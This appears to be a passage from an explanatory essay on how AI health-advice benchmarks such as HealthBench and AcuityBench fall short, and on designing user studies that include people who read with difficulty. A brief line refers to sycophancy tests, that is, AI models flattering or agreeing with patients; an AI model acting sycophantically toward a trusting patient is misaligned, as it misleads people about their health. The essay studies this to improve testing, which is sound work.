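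OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where score differences between the best models no longer mean much, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. But that test covers clinicians' use of AI, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model responds to a patient who trusts it too much.

Small differences in the wording of a grading criterion can change which referrals earn points. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), physicians mostly agreed on the urgency of 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency referral. They judged 139 to be emergencies, 134 not to be, and 180 to depend on facts the user hadn't given. For those 180, one version of the criterion requires the model to ask for the missing facts, while another also accepts conditional advice, such as "go to hospital if you can't keep water down".

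AcuityBench focuses on urgency and tests models twice on the same cases, first asking them to choose one of four levels of care and then letting them reply freely. All 12 models gave advice that wasn't urgent enough more often in free replies than when choosing a level. In clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.1% to 25.6% and GPT-5.4's from 8.5% to 17.8%. A model can apparently pick the right level of care without conveying it to the user.

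It is also hard to judge how urgent a reply's advice sounds. Two of the researchers read 132 free-form replies and agreed on the urgency only 73.3% of the time. The grading model's ratings matched theirs slightly more often than theirs matched each other's. Since two specialists with a scoring guide disagreed this often, frightened patients probably also differ in how they read phrases like "get this checked soon".

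None of these tests can show whether a user understood a limit. "I don't know what tablets you take" gets the same score whether the man reads it, skips it or misunderstands it. Bean's experiment showed that people can do badly with models that do well alone. The sycophancy tests also used scripted users. Rubric tests are still useful because they are quick and can catch a model that never asks about medicines, but a good score only justifies moving on to tests with people.

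### What a trustworthy test needs

A trustworthy test needs real users, but planting wrong advice in a sick person's chat would be unethical, so testers need two studies. In the first, volunteers work through invented cases with planted mistakes, and the testers correct them afterwards. In the second, people ask about their own health with a safety filter in place, clinicians review the answers, and the testers ask a week later what each person did. The first study measures precisely how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, and the second shows whether they behave similarly when the problem is their own.

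Testers will have to seek out volunteers who read with difficulty. In 20 of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople or paid online workers, and an online study is likely to miss people who struggle with written forms. Testers could recruit through clinics and adult reading classes, and give a short reading test because people may hide their trouble with reading. Wadhwa's team read the instructions aloud and met workers one at a time near where they worked, after group sessions in a pilot had kept quieter workers from speaking up.

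Results for these users should appear separately, because an average can improve while they do worse. Suppose confident readers made 160 of the 200 decisions in the invented example, and people who read with difficulty made 40:

| Good decisions | Fixed disclaimer | Targeted warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Confident readers (160 decisions) | 111 | 133 |
| People who read with difficulty (40 decisions) | 24 | 20 |
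| Everyone (200 decisions) | 135 | 153 |

The total number of good decisions rises by 18, but the people who most needed the warnings make four fewer. Each group, including people with low AI literacy and people with nobody else to ask, also has to be large enough to measure, since a rate based on 11 answers is weak evidence.

Some test conversations should be long, because a user who remembers a warning after one reply may have forgotten it after 20. Testers should plant some mistakes late and ask users about the assistant's limits at the end. OpenAI already runs extended test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and checks every reply instead of only the last. But the users are simulated, and the score measures how often replies comply with OpenAI's policies, not what a person would understand from them.

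Testers should repeat their tests whenever the model, the warning or the screen changes. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) also call for continuous re-evaluation in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, because models change so quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's health replies flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. A warning tested before such a change might now make people doubt more right answers than wrong ones. Testers should also update the planted mistakes to match the kinds of error the current model makes.
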